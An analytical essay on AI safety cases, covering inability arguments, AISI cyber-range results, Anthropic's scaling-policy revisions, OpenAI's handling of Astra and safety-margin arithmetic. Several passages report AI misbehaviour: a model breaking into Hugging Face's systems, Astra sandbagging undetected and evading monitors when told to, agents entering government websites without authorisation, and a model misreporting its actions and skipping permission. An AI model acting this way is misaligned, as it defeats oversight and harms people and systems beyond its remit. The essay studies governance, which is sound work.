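Supporters of inability arguments make fairly modest claims for them. Goemans and colleagues say that their template does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could prove false. They value it because it makes developers spell out reasoning they already use, so that critics can identify the step they reject. *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes a similar sketch but does not claim that a case based on it would be sound, even for near-term systems. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to allow for hidden advances in elicitation, so that a modest improvement outside the laboratory would not make a model dangerous.

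These replies support a limited use of the argument. If a model performs far below the level needed for an attack, even after skilled testers have tried hard to improve its performance, and attackers cannot obtain its weights, it is reasonable to conclude that amateurs could not use it for that attack. This conclusion becomes weaker as the model's performance approaches that level.

### How quickly an inability argument can expire

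AISI's cyber tests show that a conclusion that a model lacks dangerous abilities may not last long. In one test, The Last Ones, models attack a simulated company network that is small and weakly defended. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

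The same model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly faced the industrial part. AISI therefore warned against treating the failure as evidence that the model could not attack a power grid, as a company might have done. AISI also expected scores to keep rising with more computing power. A newer version of Mythos later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

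| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| | Newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None |
| | Newer Mythos version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

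Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

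The models had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research network. They started with a connection to the network but no login details and no instructions beyond the goal. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. To get in, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

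Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. A router error let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. But Zorz notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance.

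AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. But this is the right way to test for an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. The other conditions leave some doubt about whether either model could break into a well-defended company, but they do not help a developer prove that it couldn't.

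GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have supported the claim that it could not break into a hardened network without help. That claim may have been true of Sol, but it did not hold for the next model. About seven months passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A regulator who took a year to write a rule based on the April results would have finished too late.

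### What the rule would permit and forbid

If safety cases could rest only on showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities, OpenAI could not release GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra when the harm in question was an attack on hardened networks. OpenAI uses the term "Critical" for a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI explains that a model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to Constantin, the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI said that its own results supported the rating for both models.

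OpenAI released them with safeguards instead. In September, The National (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra would go first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI, the argument for its safety now rests on training it to refuse dangerous requests, searching for ways around those refusals and making it better aligned. These are control and trustworthiness arguments. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that accepted only inability arguments would forbid the model regardless of this improvement, even if the refusal rate reached 99.9%.

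Which models the rule would permit depends heavily on the risk model. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably pass if the rule concerned only unaided attacks on hardened networks, but it would probably fail under the main example of Goemans and colleagues, in which the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra succeeded on 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so a regulator worried only about attacks of that difficulty might still permit both. Claude Mythos Preview would probably fail the apprentice test too, since it succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises in April.

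A regulator would therefore have to decide which attackers and targets matter before it could apply the rule. It would also have to judge other dangers separately, including biological weapons, where test results are more ambiguous. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not justify releasing a more capable model without new tests and a better argument about stealth.

The rule makes most sense for models that anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot monitor or recall every copy, so nearly the only safety argument available is that the model lacks dangerous abilities. The rule is much less suited to models that run on a company's own servers, where safeguards may reduce the risk with far fewer drawbacks than a ban.

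The rule becomes far stricter if it covers building models as well as releasing them. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a misaligned model and using it internally could lead to loss of control, so a test before release might come too late. But developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and they have no validated capability model for predicting its abilities. Taken literally, the rule would let companies keep selling weaker models that had passed the tests but forbid them to train anything more capable.

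## What should follow when tests show neither danger nor safety?

A rule that accepts only inability arguments treats every model that tests cannot clear as if it were dangerous. Companies have had to decide about such models under their own policies. Under most of these policies, a company sets a capability threshold in advance, tests its models against it, and adds safeguards when a model crosses it. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

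Such a policy works only if tests can show which side of the threshold a model is on. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy in February, it admitted that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold but that it could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example.

### The ambiguous case of biology

A model crosses the first biological threshold in Anthropic's policy if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so Anthropic says it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But these results don't show that the risk is high, because someone who can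 get a correct answer to every question about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Among the 153 participants, the models' help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

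That is only somewhat reassuring, because a trial of this size can miss a large effect when success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices could finish the tasks without a model. A trial that split 153 people evenly would have an 80% chance of detecting the model's help only if the model raised the success rate to about 20%. The trial would probably miss a doubling to 10%.

The result also arrived late. Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and attributes the ambiguity of the results partly to the same delay. Researchers have to recruit volunteers, give them time to learn and wait for cells to grow, while companies release new models every few months. The delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If an old model helped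 novices considerably, its successor probably would too, but the successor might also help them even if the old model didn't.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. Its policy required these stricter safeguards for models above the threshold, but it had not established that its models had crossed it. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic says the cost to the company was reasonable.

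The safeguard's cost matters because it determines how precisely the company needs to know the probability of danger. In the earlier example, a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, and the safeguard costs a tenth as much as the halt and halves the probability of danger. Releasing the model with the safeguard is the best choice whenever the probability without it is between about 0.2% and 1.8%. A company that knows only that the probability is in that range doesn't need a better test. As the safeguard becomes more expensive, the range shrinks, and it disappears once the safeguard costs about half as much as the halt. The company must then either release the model unprotected or hold it back, depending on whether the probability is below or above 1%, which it can't determine from an ambiguous test.

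### From a promised pause to published reports

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for each level of model ability, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

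The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Many readers nevertheless took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

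The company's policy set a second threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with aims of their own. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched its previous model.

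Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to write an affirmative case and its general promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, which still includes the ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include strong arguments that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and security good enough to stop most states from stealing a model.

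Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires these reports to cover certain internal models as well as public ones, and to explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

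The reports reveal more of the company's reasoning than a list of test scores would, but the reasoning still depends on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice in the models it covers. It supports this with four narrower claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", each based on a different kind of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests. Four modest reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if the same error affects several of them. One possible shared error, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

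Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports its progress. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it, which makes it better than a general promise to be careful, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

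### Which of Anthropic's reasons follow from weak science?

Anthropic said it made the change because its tests could not show whether models had passed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone.

Only the first is about the science of testing, and it doesn't justify dropping the pause by itself. Anthropic had already shown in May 2025 that a company can respond to an ambiguous test by acting as if its model had crossed the threshold. It complained that such caution persuades nobody else. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors and governments to take expensive precautions.

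The third reason is about security and competition. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A perfect test wouldn't remove this obstacle. It could make the old policy harder to keep, because proof that a model had crossed the highest threshold would have triggered requirements that the company could not meet, forcing it to pause. Ambiguity becomes an argument against the pause only when combined with this problem. If the required safeguards aren't feasible, the company can't respond cautiously by adding them, so caution means stopping work because of evidence that may turn out to be wrong.

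The political reason is separate from both, although clearer evidence of danger might have helped the case for regulation. It also quickly became outdated, because by November 2026 members of both houses of Congress were discussing powers to block unsafe models, which Anthropic had not expected to happen soon.

Williams and Freund report another justification that does follow from weak science. Under the old policy, Anthropic judged whether its own models had crossed a high threshold, and declaring that one had would have brought heavy burdens or a halt. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, and an ambiguous test leaves far more room than a clear one to interpret the result in the company's favour.

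This position depends on a claim about competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. A pause by Anthropic alone would reduce total risk only if its next model would add more risk than leaving the lead to someone else. Capability evaluations give imperfect evidence about the risk from the model and none about the risk from giving up the lead. For the latter, Anthropic offers a forecast, and concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

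Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but they don't think it excuses everything in the new policy. If regulation is the only solution, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. The company could also have made commitments that would burden it little, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a set capability level. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment will not have the same effect.

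Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it on the day of its release in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He noted that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but not the charge that it benefited from people believing the promise was firmer than it was.

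Williams and Freund were critical at first but ended up mildly in favour. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the third. They left out short pauses, which might let a company fix a specific fault without falling behind. OpenAI tried a short pause within six months.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

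OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and would monitor all use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI therefore treated an unresolved test as a reason to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

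The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause followed an incident in which another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The pause therefore seems to have been a response to a known failure rather than to the ambiguous rating. The dates support this, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so the two weeks probably began before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. Doubt about Astra's abilities then seems to have led the company to tighten its controls.

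OpenAI estimated that monitoring an activity took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Detectors continuously checked the model's internal activity and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 18 August it said it was using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Ten days later it restarted a large run. OpenAI said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not report the results of the smaller runs, so outsiders cannot tell how strong its evidence was.

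The doubt about Astra's abilities lasted less than four weeks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A working attack on real software is strong evidence of ability, and a company can produce one safely in days. Biology has no equivalent test, because nobody can responsibly build a weapon to see whether a model's instructions work. The same policy may therefore have to cover a few weeks of ambiguity about hacking and years of it about biological weapons.

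OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. By then the main question was whether its safeguards were good enough, which was less certain than what it could do. The company had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, adding tempting opportunities to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, whereas Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

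These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in situations like the ones OpenAI tested. They are weaker evidence about other situations. OpenAI acknowledged this six days after the release, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results alongside signs that the model recognises tests.

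Monitoring is meant to catch what the tests miss, but OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, it could do so undetected. When told to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it instructed the model to behave this way and has found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. Undetected sandbagging matters most for dangers that OpenAI has not already assumed the model can cause. The company doesn't need to trust a low hacking score, because it has already given Astra the highest rating for that danger, but it would have to trust a low biology score to argue that the model was safe without biology safeguards.

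Later that month OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was abandoning the release to work on future models, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Beaumont also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

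This was an easier decision than the one about Astra in August, because the tests had found a fault. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the situation to that of a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. The episode shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch over bad results on tests of conduct, but it provides little evidence of what the company would do with a model that got good results on unreliable tests.

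### How firmly have companies promised to stop?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back in 2026, but their policies oblige them to do so only under limited conditions.

| Policy | When the company promises to hold back | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Before training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm, unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A competitor passes the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
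| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, clearly no competitor soon will, and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Before deploying a High model, and during development of a Critical one, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The company's leaders judge the safeguards sufficient (they may reject the advice of its internal safety group), or another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |

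OpenAI's promise is the broader of the two now in force because it applies even when competitors are close behind and also covers cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking skill like Astra's would not by itself trigger anything there. But OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It also doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", and its leaders make the decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework as its models were reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

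Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, have begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic says these rules require developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks and to be open about how they do so. A company could publish a framework that contains no promise to halt, or one as narrow as Anthropic's.

Anthropic's narrow promise soon became relevant. Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the remaining threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,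 not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, but together they make it hard to say what the policy now requires. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so a forecast could be enough to trigger it. But the promise applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, which it is unlikely to have while several rivals release models of similar ability. So in practice Anthropic can conclude that it has reached the most serious threshold in its policy and still have no obligation to stop.

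Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, according to a 30 November report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down.

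Both companies have therefore been more cautious in practice than a narrow reading of their policies requires. That is welcome, but a company is free to reverse a voluntary decision, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when it has most to lose by stopping. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's own process. Ambiguous test results strengthen his argument because they leave more to the judgement of whoever interprets them. A policy could reduce that discretion by requiring the company to treat a model that might have crossed a threshold as if it had, unless someone with no stake in the launch agrees to an exception. OpenAI came close to following the first part of such a rule when it acted on a rating it could not rule out, but it kept the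 decision about whether to make an exception to itself.

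## Can a safety margin be set without a validated model of AI capabilities?

If a policy treats a model as dangerous whenever it might have crossed a threshold, whoever writes the policy has to decide how close counts as "might". Engineers in other fields use a safety margin, which leaves room for error. To set one for an AI model, a company has to know how large the error in its tests could be. Stopping 20 points early is enough if a test could be 20 points too low, but not if it could be 60 points too low. Safety margins still appeal to people who accept that AI tests are unreliable, because they seem to make the unreliability manageable.

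### What engineers need to know

An engineer designing a bridge beam estimates the load it will carry and its strength, the load at which it would break. Both vary, since traffic changes from day to day and two beams from the same mill break at slightly different loads. So the engineer also needs to know how much each one varies, usually given as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The figure for load comes from traffic counts, and the figure for strength comes from laboratories that break samples of steel.

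The reliability index combines these numbers. If *R* is the average strength, *S* the average load, and *r* and *s* their standard deviations, the index is

*β* = (*R* − *S*) / √(*r*² + *s*²).

The reliability index is the average strength minus the average load, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations of strength and load. It measures how many standard deviations separate the average case from failure. If load and strength vary independently and both follow a bell curve, the index also determines the probability that the load will exceed the strength.

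For an AI model, the load corresponds to what the model can do, and the strength to the ability level at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test of hacking skill, and the company's best guess is that danger begins at 100. If the standard deviation is 6 points for the model's ability and 8 for the danger level, the combined standard deviation is √(36 + 64), or 10. The 30-point gap then gives an index of 3, and the chance that the model has already reached the danger level is about 0.1%. If both standard deviations are four times as large, the combined standard deviation is 40, the index falls to 0.75 and the chance rises to about 23%.

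| Combined standard deviation | Reliability index | Chance of being over the line, with bell curves | Highest possible chance, whatever the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 7% | 31% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 23% | 64% |

The model scores 70 and the threshold is 100 in every row, so a company that knows only those two numbers can't tell whether its 30-point margin is ample or nearly worthless. The difference would change what a regulator should do. If we use the earlier formula for halting and assume that a model over the threshold would cause a catastrophe, a halt is justified in the first row only if the catastrophe would be at least about 740 times as bad as a needless halt, while in the last row it need only be 3.4 times as bad.

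The final column uses Cantelli's inequality to give the worst case without assuming bell curves. Real distributions are rarely that bad. Steelmakers have broken enough samples to check the shape of theirs, but AI developers have no comparable record.

Better tests alone would reduce the risk only modestly. In the last row, the standard deviations were 24 for the model's ability and 32 for the danger level. A perfect test would remove only the first uncertainty, lowering the chance that the model's ability exceeds the danger level from 23% to 17%. To lower it much further, the company would have to learn more about where the danger level lies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), says that it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

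The index also assumes that errors are scattered evenly around the true value, but weak elicitation lowers every score. If the model's ability is on average 15 points higher than its score, the chance in the first row rises from 0.1% to about 7%, even if the scatter stays the same.

### Margins in company policies

AI companies have built margins into their policies in several ways, most directly by setting an alarm below the danger level. Barnett and Thiergart explain that evaluators look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and the gap between the two gives the company time to prepare safeguards. They found this "safety buffer" stated openly in Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and implied in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's later policies. DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold that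 a model should reach before it reaches the level of ability the company considers critical.

The alarm can fail in two ways. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the company expected, so that a model crosses it between two rounds of tests. Or there may be no gap, because the same improvement produces both. More frequent testing fixes only the first problem.

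Results on AISI's hardest cyber range give some idea of what a missing gap would look like. An alarm set to go off at one success in ten would not have gone off for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra would then have far exceeded the threshold. The jump may partly reflect the scoring, since a test that records only complete success hides partial progress. Counting the steps each model finished might have given some warning.

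Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a precursor for its two thresholds on automated AI research. If a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider it below both thresholds. Once a model could, the company would begin testing for the thresholds themselves. The precursor helped determine when to start testing, but it didn't make the later judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 any easier.

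The same policy also set intervals for re-testing. Anthropic would consider a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last one. Effective compute measures progress by how much more computing power an older model would have needed in training to do as well on the relevant tasks. A fourfold increase could therefore come from four times as many chips, better algorithms, or a mix of the two. Below that level, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary unless six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated or the responsible officer asked for it.

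A fourfold interval is safe only if a fourfold increase can't take a model from clearly below the threshold to over it. Knowing that would require a validated model of AI capabilities, which nobody has. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question, and said it counted elicitation gains in months because it had no better measure of them. For a model just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, but the policy did not specify how much less.

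It is also hard to say how long the interval would last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. If it falls threefold a year, better algorithms alone would use up a fourfold interval in about 15 months; if tenfold, in about seven. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A company can measure its own models more directly than Epoch AI can measure the whole field, so its intervals need not be that uncertain. But it would still be estimating danger from computing power without a tested method for doing so.

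A third kind of margin lowers the alarm threshold because tests may not elicit everything a model can do. Anthropic included some "headroom" in case customers modified a model or thieves improved it in the months after testing. It considered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use and assumed no surprising advances. It also admitted that estimating the effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

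The assumption about surprises leaves out the cases where an allowance matters most. An allowance would have needed to be at least 66 percentage points to cover GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at exploiting buffer overflows when it was given new scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task may learn the missing parts from material in its prompt, without further training, and could then complete the whole task.

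Test scores can also overstate what an AI can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents' abilities, describes in its *Notes* a March 2026 study of code written by recent agents. About half of the code that passed a standard test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. A company that added the same allowance to every score would be too cautious about some abilities and not cautious enough about others.

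### What the European code and the Berkeley recommendations ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the safety margin a formal commitment. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

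Under the safety and security chapter, a company defines tiers of risk in terms of measurable abilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after testing, that the assessment was wrong, and that people will get around the safeguards. Before putting the model on the market, the company must give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

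The Code sets no formula or minimum for the size of the margin. It also lets companies express risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which leaves no obvious way to measure how far a risk is from "critical". A company could comply by describing a margin it chose by judgement. METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based on the Code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

The clause offers the beginnings of a method for setting a margin. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties a margin should reflect. Engineers would recognise this as scatter, the spread of actual results around predictions. If companies reported how far off their earlier assessments were, the AI Office could compare those errors with the margins they now propose.

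In 2025, researchers at Berkeley made recommendations on where a risk from AI becomes intolerable. They were writing for the 16 organisations that had promised, at a summit in Seoul the year before, to say which risks they would consider intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The recommendations cover eight categories of risk, from chemical weapons to economic disruption, and propose specific thresholds for some of them. Because the data are limited and AI is changing quickly, the researchers advise companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to prevent harm instead of reacting to it.

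This is sensible advice about when to choose a threshold, since a company that waited for perfect data would never choose one. But neither the Berkeley recommendations nor the Code provides a way to calculate how far below the threshold to stop.

Calculating a margin also requires a figure for the chance of being over the line that society will accept. In the invented example with a combined standard deviation of 20, a company that accepts a 1% chance needs a margin of about 47 points, while one that accepts 0.1% needs about 62. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it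 would tolerate, often because its policy used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest stating the tolerance directly as a risk threshold. Such a threshold might require that the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, which specifies an ability. A risk threshold helps in setting a margin because it makes the danger point explicit, but a company would still have to turn its test results into probabilities of harm.

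### How long would a six-month margin last?

A safety margin measured in months assumes that each month brings roughly as much progress as earlier months did. In November 2026, OpenAI published data that cast doubt on this assumption. The data concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

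METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

A company that had set a six-month margin using the old rate would have allowed for a fall of 0.011, which takes about 26 days at the new rate. Under its policy, Anthropic had about a month to finish a full assessment once a model had triggered one, so such a margin could have run out before the tests ended.

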